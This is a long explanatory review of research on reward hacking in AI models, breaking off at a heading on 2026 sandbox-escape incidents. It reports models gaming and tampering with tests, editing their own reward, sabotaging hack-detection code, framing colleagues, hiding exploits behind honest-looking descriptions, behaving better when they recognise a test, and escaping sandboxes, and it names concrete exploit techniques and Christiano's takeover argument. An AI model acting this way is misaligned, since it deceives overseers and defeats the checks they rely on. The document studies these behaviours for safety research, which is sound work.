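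These experiments can't show how often exploitation takes over in ordinary training, because researchers chose settings where models could find exploits. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes six small environments that its researchers adjusted until training converged to a high hack rate. Wu and Tang deliberately gave their models access to the tests, and EleutherAI focused on GPT-OSS after its Qwen3 runs produced too little exploitation to study. These choices make sense for research on detection and prevention, but published runs probably overstate how often a model exploits a typical loophole as a result. But the runs were also short and the models small, so a loophole that went unused for a few hundred steps might still be exploited in a commercial training run.

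## Experiments on the spread to tampering and other misconduct

A model that has learned to cheat on one test might have learned a single trick, or it might have learned that cheating earns reward in general. These are hard to tell apart during training because both produce the same exploits. Researchers have therefore trained models to exploit rewards and then given them an opportunity to do something worse. In some experiments they look for reward tampering, and in others they look for misconduct that earns no reward, such as sabotage.

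### From flattery to tampering

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a model at Anthropic on a series of environments with increasingly blatant exploits. In the early environments, the model earned reward by flattering users, for example by echoing their political views. In a later environment, it could earn reward by altering a checklist to hide that it had not finished its tasks. The researchers then put the model in an environment where it could edit the code that computed its reward. They never trained it there, so any tampering had to carry over from the earlier exploits.

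| Model | Trials | Edited its own reward | Also edited tests to hide this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the whole series | 32,768 | 45 (0.14%) | 7 (0.02%) |
| Trained only to be helpful | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |

Zero cases in 100,000 trials means that the second model's true rate is very probably below 0.003%, so the series made tampering at least 45 times more common. A claim of escalation needs this comparison with an untrained agent. However, the trained model left its reward alone in 99.86% of trials, and the final step to tampering was small, because altering a checklist already means falsifying a record that someone else uses to judge the work.

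Even a rate of 0.14% could matter if training later rewarded the tampering. Under the steady rule from the models of training, where log-odds rise by 0.1 per step, an exploit that starts at 0.14% reaches 50% at step 66, while one that starts at 0.003% reaches it at step 104. The main harm from learning milder exploits might therefore be that it makes tampering common enough to occur and be rewarded during training.

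Denison and colleagues also retrained the model to stop gaming the early environments. Tampering became rarer but did not disappear, so training away the exploits developers know about may not remove everything the model learned from them.

### Misconduct that earns no reward

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) looked for a wider kind of spread. It builds on an effect called emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues had found earlier. In their work, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also began to lie and give dangerous advice in conversations unrelated to code.

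MacDiarmid and colleagues asked whether exploits learned in reinforcement learning have the same effect. They first trained a model on synthetic documents that described three ways to cheat on coding tests: returning an object that counts as equal to anything, exiting the program with a success code before the tests could fail, and rewriting how the testing software reports failures. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to these exploits.

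When the model learned to exploit the tests, it also scored higher on separate tests of misalignment, although training had not rewarded any of the misaligned behaviour. In one misalignment test, the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, and it sabotaged the work in 12% of attempts. Misalignment stayed low when the researchers prevented hacking, for instance by penalising it, so it is unlikely that the synthetic documents or the coding practice caused the misconduct by themselves.

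In a second comparison, the researchers added a line to the training prompt telling the model that reward hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still exploited the tests more than 99% of the time, but its final misalignment was 75% to 90% lower than that of the model trained without the line. Both models earned the same kind of reward for the same exploits, so the exploits alone can't explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that language models learn to associate forbidden cheating with other bad conduct from the many descriptions of cheaters in their training text, and that permission breaks this association.

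This result shows the difference between hack rate and severity more clearly than any of the loophole experiments. Exploitation was almost complete in both cases, but the harm outside the coding tasks depended mostly on what the model had learned to associate with exploitation.

### A partial replication

Researchers outside Anthropic can't use its models' weights or its training environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom therefore repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from GPT-OSS. Their paper is *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). In one version, they trained the models on roughly 70,000 synthetic documents about the exploits. In another, the prompt described the exploits and included an instruction not to use them.

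All four models learned the exploits from the prompts at most KL penalty strengths, despite the instruction. After training on documents, both Olmo models learned them and neither GPT-OSS model did. Misalignment appeared much less consistently than the exploits. The table gives the rates for two runs of each Olmo model trained on documents.

| Run | Average of six tests | Open-ended questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
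|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, run 1 | 12.8% | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| 7 billion, run 2 | 10.0% | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| 32 billion, run 1 | 6.3% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| 32 billion, run 2 | 5.7% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

Judging from the averages, the remaining two tests contributed almost nothing. In the first run, 84% of the total comes from a single scenario in which the model could frame a colleague. The 12.8% average therefore reflects a model that misbehaved most of the time in that scenario and rarely in the others. Other runs of the same recipe gave rates of 65% and 39% in that scenario, so chance plays a large part.

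When the models learned the exploits from prompts instead, the most misaligned runs averaged between 4.0% and 6.4%. For comparison, Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model on insecure code, the method that first produced emergent misalignment, and its average rose by only about 4 points. These open models may be less prone to emergent misalignment than Claude, whichever narrow misbehaviour they learn.

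The replication also trained control models in the same way but with the exploits disabled. The larger Olmo model was clearly more misaligned than its control. The difference was less certain for the smaller Olmo model, because its control had also drifted towards misalignment. Training on the documents about reward hacking raised the misalignment scores of the larger Olmo and GPT-OSS models even before reinforcement learning, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their models. Some of the misconduct in the replication may therefore come from the documents rather than from reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

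In a third version, which accidentally combined documents and prompts, all four models learned to hack. Misalignment rose significantly in three of them and fell significantly in the larger GPT-OSS model. A model can learn to exploit its reward without becoming more misaligned in other ways, at least by these tests.

The rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's because Golechha and colleagues changed the judge. The original judge sometimes counted gibberish or confusion from small models as misalignment, while the new one counted only clear cases, such as evil intent, power-seeking or deliberate harm. A stricter judge lowers the rates but doesn't explain why they vary so much between tests.

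Another possible explanation is that some models learned the exploits by rote. With a stronger KL penalty, models more often attempted an honest solution in their written reasoning, then used the exploit in their answer without mentioning it. If the exploit is a memorised pattern, using it need not involve anything like a decision to cheat, so less may carry over to other misconduct. Golechha and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis because the comparison rests on very few runs.

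They found no clear benefit from inoculation prompts. They trained the smaller Olmo model with six additions to its prompt, ranging from a request to hack to a warning that hacking is misaligned. The model learned the exploits every time, soonest when the prompt asked for them. On the monitor and colleague tests, misalignment was highest after training with inoculation prompts, the reverse of what MacDiarmid and colleagues found. This is weak evidence against the technique because it comes from one small model and misalignment rates were low overall, but it shows that the effect of permitting hacks depends on the model or the training.

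### A model trained in 80 vulnerable environments

Anthropic's *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (August 2026) reports that a model trained in 80 vulnerable environments was exploiting the reward in 40% of episodes by the end of training. The model complied with about 29% of dangerous requests, compared with a baseline of 0.7%, and its misconduct occurred mainly where a grader was present.

The 40% is an average, so exploitation could still be complete in some environments and absent in others. The roughly 40-fold rise in compliance with dangerous requests is a large increase in severity, because helping with them harms people outside the training environment. But the misconduct was concentrated around graders, which limits its breadth. A model that had become harmful in general would have no reason to behave better when nothing was grading it. None of these figures measures reward tampering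 separately, so they can't show whether gaming leads to it.

Misconduct might cluster around graders for either of two reasons. The model may act on what it expects the grader to reward, in which case changing that expectation should change its behaviour. Or the grader may resemble the training environments and trigger whatever behaviour the model learned there. The difference matters to developers because a model of the first kind would behave well under a grader that rewarded good behaviour, while a model of the second kind might not.

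### Changing what a model expects the grader to reward

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for the first explanation. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

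Such reasoning is suggestive but unreliable as a measure, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down. A model may also distrust claims about graders that appear in a prompt. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the belief into the model. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders reward Python programs that use list comprehensions (a compact way of building lists), while the user or developer prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences.

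Both copies then write programs. The grader gap is the rate of comprehensions in the first copy minus the rate in the second:

grader gap = rate(grader wants comprehensions, the other party wants loops) − rate(grader wants loops, the other party wants comprehensions)

A model that always follows the grader's preference has a gap of 100 points, and one that always follows the other party's has a gap of −100. A model that ignores both has a gap of 0, however often it writes comprehensions, because its default tendency affects both rates equally and cancels out. The opposing preference is essential because, if the documents mentioned only the grader, a model might infer that users wanted comprehensions too and write them for that reason.

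The researchers measured the grader gap in checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. The gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When they instead set two other parties against each other, such as the user and the developer, the gap stayed near zero. Reinforcement learning had thus made the model more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

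Programming style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the test with honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it could not finish without it. In a second task, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. One copy of the model had learned that graders reward finishing the task by any means, and another that they reward admitting failure. Which belief the researchers had instilled made little difference to the early checkpoint's honesty but heavily affected the late one's.

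They also tested two models that Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, had trained to exploit rewards. For the one based on GPT-OSS-120B, the gap on comprehensions rose from 33 points to 86. A gap of 86 could mean, for example, that the model uses whichever style the grader rewards 93% of the time. The gap changed far less for the other model, based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that hacking was less deeply ingrained in it.

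This is good evidence that learning to exploit rewards can make a model more attentive to graders in general. But the two Redwood models show that the size of this effect varies, and the unmodified GPT-OSS model already had a gap of 33. Højmark and colleagues stress that neither trait implies the other. A model might always skip difficult tests out of habit, without any representation of a grader, and a reward-seeking model might behave perfectly as long as it expects good behaviour to score well.

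The measure also can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The o3 checkpoints came from before safety training, so they don't show how reward-seeking the released model was.

### Misconduct behind a cue

Experiments without a grader or reward support the second explanation, that a grader works as a cue. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to imitate bad examples, then applied common remedies for emergent misalignment. The remedies usually worked on standard test questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" The researchers then added details resembling the bad examples to the questions.

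| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | With a cue from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users request for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

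The cue in the first three rows was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. In the last row, it was a note that the answer was for a class. Neither cue is a request for anything harmful, and the models' answers were worse than anything in their training data. For example, one answer from a model trained on insecure code for teaching was that women belong in the kitchen.

The cue can also be a topic. GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It then gave no misaligned answers to the standard question about making money, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned the maritime industry.

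Training on harmless examples afterwards reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.41% when a cue was present, whereas mixing harmless examples with the bad ones left it above 20%. A model treated with either remedy would pass a standard test. If a cue that triggers misaligned answers 22.3% of the time appears in one conversation out of a hundred, and the model otherwise behaves well, a tester who samples 300 ordinary conversations has about an even chance of seeing no misaligned answers.

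Inoculation prompts can become cues for misaligned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that described this as its job. When a later test reused that prompt, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. The second figure is more relevant to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. In another experiment, the inoculation prompt was about adopting unexpected characters, and even an instruction never to adopt one could trigger the unwanted persona.

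MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen something similar in their own model. After ordinary training from human feedback, it behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in some agentic tasks. The large benefit they measured from inoculation could therefore be overstated, if some misalignment remained but appeared only with cues that their tests did not include. Dubiński and colleagues used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, so their work raises this possibility but does not show that it happened.

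These findings mean that the model's motive can't be inferred just from the fact that it misbehaved mainly around graders. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to keep the grader in place and change only what the model expects it to reward, as the o3 experiment did.

### Does a model that games its grades want high grades?

Paul Christiano, who helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, argues that this kind of learning could end in a loss of human control. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his argument from a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He argues that training rewards systems for high scores, not for helping people, and that as systems become more capable, they learn to game the grading and then treat people as obstacles. He pointed to an agent that had lied to a software maintainer during an evaluation.

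Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, while people are powerless to stop them. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the risk within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk for the next year is closer to 10% than to 1%.

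The experiments provide more evidence for some steps of the argument than for others. They show that models learn to game grades, and that this can spread to sabotage, dishonesty and occasionally tampering. The growing grader gap in o3 suggests that reinforcement learning can also make models more generally responsive to what earns reward. No experiment shows a model pursuing reward over long periods or trying to take control of the people who grade it. The low rates are only somewhat reassuring, because a takeover would have to succeed only once, and Christiano is worried about systems much more capable than the ones in these studies.

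In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner disputes the idea that reward becomes the agent's goal. Turner argues that reward changes the network, and that the trained agent need not represent it at all. When an action earns reward, the algorithm strengthens whatever internal processes led to that action. Those processes might concern finishing a maze or pleasing a user. In one experiment, an agent earned reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

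On Turner's view, even a capable agent may never tamper with its reward. Early in training the agent doesn't try tampering, so training doesn't reinforce tampering. By the time it understands that it could tamper, it already cares about other things and could foresee that rewarding itself would change those aims. The idealised agent of Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, has to treat control over the reward as a possible goal from the start. Turner's claim is about what training produces by default, and it doesn't rule out agents that come to seek reward.

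Inoculation prompting is some of the best evidence for Turner's position. If reward simply became the goal, two models that earned it through the same exploits should have turned out much alike, but one line of prompt text greatly changed how MacDiarmid and colleagues' models behaved elsewhere. The conditional misalignment results also support Turner's position, because those models learned behaviours tied to particular contexts, including some that no reward had ever favoured.

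The o3 checkpoints are harder to fit with a strong version of the argument. Their behaviour followed what the grader would supposedly reward, even when the developer wanted the opposite. Language models have also been trained on text about graders, rewards and reinforcement learning before this training begins. A model can work out what a grader will reward in an environment it has never seen, so it doesn't need to have practised that particular exploit.

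Takeover would still be possible if Turner is right, but developers would need a different remedy. The model that sabotaged research software gained no reward by doing so, and an agent with other harmful aims could be as dangerous as one that wants high scores. Developers can improve the conduct of a reward-seeking model by improving the grader, at least while the model expects to be graded. If a model has instead picked up bad habits from cheating, they would have to prevent the exploits or change what the model associates with them.

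Better graders also make it harder to tell whether the problem has gone away. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* Christiano's observation that systems can notice tests and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. A reward-seeking model and an honest one may then give the same answers throughout testing. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

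## Tests of finished models

A finished model earns no reward on a test because the score is no longer used to train it. If it exploits the scoring anyway, it is probably repeating something it learned in training. These tests therefore show how far exploitation extends beyond the environments where it was rewarded, but not whether it would keep increasing with further training.

### One model on two sets of tasks

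METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes tests of OpenAI's o3. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran o3 on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. o3 exploited the scoring in 0.7% of HCAST runs and about 30% of RE-Bench runs. On one RE-Bench task, it did so in every run.

METR suggests o3 may have exploited RE-Bench more because it could read the entire scoring function there. The tasks may also have been harder, and the software that ran the model was different.

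Some of these exploits were tampering. In one task, o3 was asked to write a fast program for graphics chips. Its program found the correct answer the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that it seemed to finish almost instantly. In another run, o3 redefined equality so that any comparison with its output returned true. METR asked o3 ten times whether the first of these plans followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. These runs can't show whether gaming led to tampering, because there was no comparison model.

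METR also tried different prompts on a task about speeding up a training script, running each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. When the prompt said the task would help scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned an exploit in 14 of 20 runs.

A software engineer later repeated this test on a small scale. o3 exploited the task in 10 of 10 runs, and neither an explicit ban on copying the reference model nor a thorough rewrite of the instructions helped. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification cut exploitation to 3 of 10 runs. A difference this large would arise by chance about 0.3% of the time. The warning may have worked because it implied that an exploit would get no reward, whereas a request not to cheat doesn't change the reward. This would fit the evidence that reinforcement learning made o3 more responsive to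 what graders reward. But the engineer used only one task and one language-model judge, and exploitation returned when the task was presented as an ordinary request from a colleague.

### Faulty and impossible tests

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested three commercial coding agents on 154 hard programming problems. Each agent could read and edit the files that tested its program. Nine problems were ambiguous, meaning the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. The table counts memorised answers and changes to the tests as exploits.

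| Agent | Exploits, 145 sound problems | Exploits, 9 ambiguous problems | Heuristic solutions, sound problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 44.4% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 33.3% | 20.7% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.7% | 22.2% | 0% |

Codex exploited five problems, four of them ambiguous. Its overall rate of 3.2% therefore comes mostly from the ambiguous problems, which make up 6% of the set. Nine ambiguous problems are too few to rank the agents, but all three agents exploited them at a much higher rate than the sound problems.

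The last column shows how much the rate of reward hacking depends on its definition. A heuristic solution might solve small inputs properly and return a fixed guess for large ones. Gabor and colleagues consider such solutions undesirable but don't count them as reward hacking. If they did, Claude Code's rate on sound problems would rise from 2.1% to 22.8%.

For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for existing programming problems so that no correct program could pass them. Any pass therefore reveals an exploit, so no judge is needed to identify cheating. They found that leading models often cheated and that stronger models generally cheated more.

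These rates don't measure how often a model exploits tests on ordinary tasks. A model that solves 90% of ordinary problems honestly and exploits the tests on 40% of the rest would have a hack rate of 4% on ordinary problems and 40% on impossible ones. Some exploits on impossible problems are fairly benign, such as correcting a plainly wrong test, although the agents had instructions not to change the tests. The method also misses exploits that fail. On EvilGenie's sound problems, Claude Code sometimes memorised a few expected answers and still failed the visible tests.

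Models don't always cheat when a task is impossible. Gabor and colleagues report that GPT-5 cheated on about 0% of one set of impossible problems in *ImpossibleBench* and Claude Sonnet 4 on about 5%, far less than on the ambiguous problems. They suggest that a model is more likely to memorise a valid alternative answer than a wrong one.

### Is exploitation a last resort?

In training, exploits spread more easily when honest attempts rarely earn reward. Finished models might likewise exploit a test mainly when they are unlikely to pass it honestly. If so, exploitation should become more common as tasks get harder, even if the loopholes stay the same.

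*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as searching logs, rebuilding damaged data and speeding up programs. Every task had an honest solution. The hard versions had more data, tighter limits and more checks than the standard ones, but offered the same exploits. A typical honest solution took 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones.

| Model | Success, standard tasks | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, hard tasks |
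|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The hack rate rose with difficulty for all 13 models, which supports the idea that models exploit tasks as a last resort. But difficulty explains little of the variation between models, since a failing model must also be inclined to cheat. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 succeeded about equally often on the standard tasks, yet only o3 exploited them. DeepSeek-V3 failed more often than either and rarely exploited anything.

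Models also exploit tasks they can do honestly. In one task, o3 had to extract records from a large log, which takes about eight tool calls. It found a file meant for the grader and copied the answers from it, which took two calls. When Thaman removed access to that file, o3 solved the task honestly, and its answer was correct either way.

Closing the loopholes across the whole benchmark cut the average hack rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. If models had exploited only tasks they would otherwise fail, the success rate should have dropped by up to 5.7 points. However, some exploits would have failed the hidden grading anyway, so this is only moderate evidence that models also exploit tasks they could solve.

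This benchmark has only 60 steps per type of task, so small differences between models mean little. The rise on hard tasks and the gap between the two DeepSeek models are much larger. A single exploit in 60 steps would be 1.7%, so the 0.4% rates that Thaman lists for some types can't be simple shares of runs.

Difficulty had a similar effect in games. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* gave models text games and a file system containing planted exploits, such as a hidden solution file. The researchers made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, and two other puzzles harder by adding disks or shuffling more tiles. Hack rates rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games, although each combination had only ten runs.

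If a model exploits tests because it has no acceptable way to fail, allowing it to give up should reduce the exploitation. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested this in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. In one setting, a model had to complete several written tasks, but the file for one was empty. The automatic check covered only the format, so the model could pass by inventing an answer. When the prompt allowed it to skip tasks it couldn't solve, the hack rate fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. A similar option worked less well on programming problems with a wrong test. Averaged over these settings, it greatly reduced exploitation by OpenAI's and xAI's models, but left it unchanged or slightly higher for the others.

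Models exploit rewards partly because other approaches have failed and partly because exploitation takes less effort, and some do so much more readily than others.

### Reasoning training and reasoning effort

Some of the difference between models seems to come from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models from before and after such training, across eight settings that included sales, customer service and programming. The later model exploited more in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. This pattern makes sense if exploits carry over most easily to tasks like those in training, which included many coding problems.

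DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, which share the same base model, differed even more in Thaman's benchmark, with exploit rates of 0.6% and 13.9%. From that base, R1-Zero was trained only with reinforcement learning, while V3 was trained mainly to imitate examples. Such comparisons can't isolate a model's inclination to exploit, because training also changes what the model can do. For example, some of the earlier models in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' pairs made too little progress in the complicated settings to reach an exploit.

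Giving a model more time to reason matters less. All six models in this comparison exploited more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Both Claude models exploited at least as often with no reasoning as with any amount of it. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploitation. Longer reasoning can help a model find an exploit, or identify it as unwanted.

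### Instructions not to exploit

Prompts can greatly reduce exploitation, though METR's tests of o3 found little effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the specific exploit in each setting, and average rates fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. In the sales setting, where a model could reach its quota by recording invalid sales, exploitation almost disappeared. Developers can rarely write such precise instructions, because they don't know all the loopholes.

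When developers ban the methods they know about, models may switch to others. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and checked all 1,518 runs individually. The strictest prompt cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from looking up published solutions towards probing the test infrastructure. Four models cheated more under a prompt meant to prevent it, though some of those increases may be due to chance because each model had only 23 runs per prompt.

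In the text games, telling models that they would be replaced if they lost barely changed the hack rate, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked less when told this. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced hacking for every model but didn't eliminate it.

### How near-zero and near-certain rates average out

In both METR's o3 results and the EvilGenie results, exploitation is rare on most tasks and a few tasks account for much of it, so the average rate is low. Repeated runs of the same task tend to turn out alike because some of its features, such as a visible scoring function or a faulty test, are the same in every run.

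This can happen if an agent's log-odds of exploiting follow a bell curve across tasks. With a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 5, its average hack rate is about 17%. But its rate is below 10% on 71% of the tasks and above 90% on about 7%, so only about a fifth of the tasks fall in between.

The results also vary between kinds of exploit. In the text games, GPT-5.4 never read the hidden solution file but exploited bugs in the game's code in 28% of runs. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's private instructions in 60% of runs but tried to edit them in only 5.7%. An average over these exploits is a poor predictor of what either model would do with a new one.

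Exploitation can also become more frequent within a single run. In the text-game study, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of the earlier ones. The models often played several games before their first exploit, and after that they nearly always exploited again. A model that starts exploiting in the sixth game and never stops would exploit five of ten games but 95 of a hundred. Partial exploitation in a short test could therefore become almost complete in a long deployment.

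The researchers call this behaviour "addictive", but a simpler explanation may be that reusing the solution file takes almost no effort once the model has found it, and that the model's earlier actions remain in its context as an example to follow. Clearing the context between games, while telling the model where the file is, would help separate these explanations.

The spread was narrower in Thaman's benchmark, where o3's hack rates for the four types of task ranged from 7.5% to 14.5%, although rates for individual steps could still have differed more.

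### What judges and hidden tests miss

Every rate also depends on how researchers detect exploits. METR compared two methods on runs of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language-model monitor found four exploits and a search for suspiciously high scores found three, but both methods found only two of the same ones. If the methods miss exploits independently, the estimated total is about six, one more than the five METR found. The total would be higher if some exploits were hard for any method to detect.

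Hidden tests, which the agent never sees, are also an imperfect way to detect exploits. In EvilGenie, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were exploits, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest programs that were too slow or missed a special case. Other heuristic solutions passed the hidden tests.

Language-model judges did better on these short programs. GPT-5 gave one false positive on the sound problems and missed no known exploit. Gabor and colleagues report that a judge missed 16.7% of exploits on METR's more complex tasks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of runs without exploits. METR found exploits in 18 of 789 runs by GPT-5, or 2.3%. At that rate, such a judge would correctly flag about 19 runs in every thousand and wrongly flag about 45, so people would still need to review the flagged runs.

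Checks for missed exploits are often too small. Thaman reviewed 50 runs that the automatic rules had not flagged and found no exploits. That result is consistent with exploits in up to 6% of unflagged runs, about as high as the benchmark's average hack rate. Reading a model's reasoning would also miss some exploits, since 28% of the exploits came with no stated rationale.

Planted exploits solve much of this problem, because software can record exactly when a model uses one. But such a test covers only the exploits its designers thought of. It may also count a model as exploiting the task when it only opened a solution file while exploring.

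### The newest models

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It compares how often 20 models cheat in ordinary agent tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

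| Model | Hack rate, mean of 25 scenarios |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Recently released models can still exploit rewards. With 25 scenarios, a rate of about 4% could mean that a model cheated occasionally in all of them or every time in one.

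Another benchmark suggests the second pattern for Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports cheating rates near zero in almost every environment but substantial cheating in two, for an average of about 10%. Opus 5.5 averaged about 30% on the same benchmark, although Gray Swan gives the two models equal rates. A model's hack rate depends on the tasks, and even the ranking of models can change with them.

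Developers' own tests also show improvement. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary, Anthropic's April 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, exploited 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. A prompt against hacking lowered these rates to 20.0% and 37.5%. On impossible computer-use tasks, the same kind of prompt cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6% with it.

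In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a larger change on difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI built this test after a known incident, so the result is better evidence that it fixed a familiar problem than of how the model would handle a new one.

Rates in ordinary use look far lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions inside the company. Most completions give a model no reason to do this, and one agent task can involve many completions. If each task took 100 completions, a rate of 0.01% could affect up to 1% of tasks.

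Newer models might exploit less in general, or they might exploit less only on old tests because they can now solve them honestly. In EvilGenie, exploitation fell across successive Anthropic reasoning models, but there was no significant trend across all developers. Gabor and colleagues can't rule out that exploitation has moved to harder tasks, because their benchmark stayed the same while the models improved. Models with no measured exploits began to exploit on Thaman's hard tasks, which makes this plausible. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flawed programming task after peralice raised the target score so that it was no longer easy to reach. A fair comparison would match tasks to each model's ability, so that every model solves its tasks honestly at the same rate.

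Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. On one task, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results tentative. If Fable 5.2 can also recognise such tests without being told, its low cheating rates on them understate how often it would cheat elsewhere.

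The exploitation had also become harder to catch. peralice at first mistook several flagged runs for grader errors because Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions looked honest. But the numbers in the descriptions differed from those in the code, which hid what the solutions did.

GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, still considers it misaligned. Mowshowitz finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This judgement is based on use of the model rather than a measured rate, and it concerns a mild form of exploitation that tests for tampering and forbidden shortcuts could easily miss.

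## Investigated incidents of 2026

Researchers normally test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where an exploit can damage only the test. In several 2026 evaluations, agents got out of the sandbox or worked in one that mistakenly had an open internet connection, and reached systems belonging to other organisations. Investigators have since reconstructed what happened from the agents' transcripts.

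### The attack on Hugging Face

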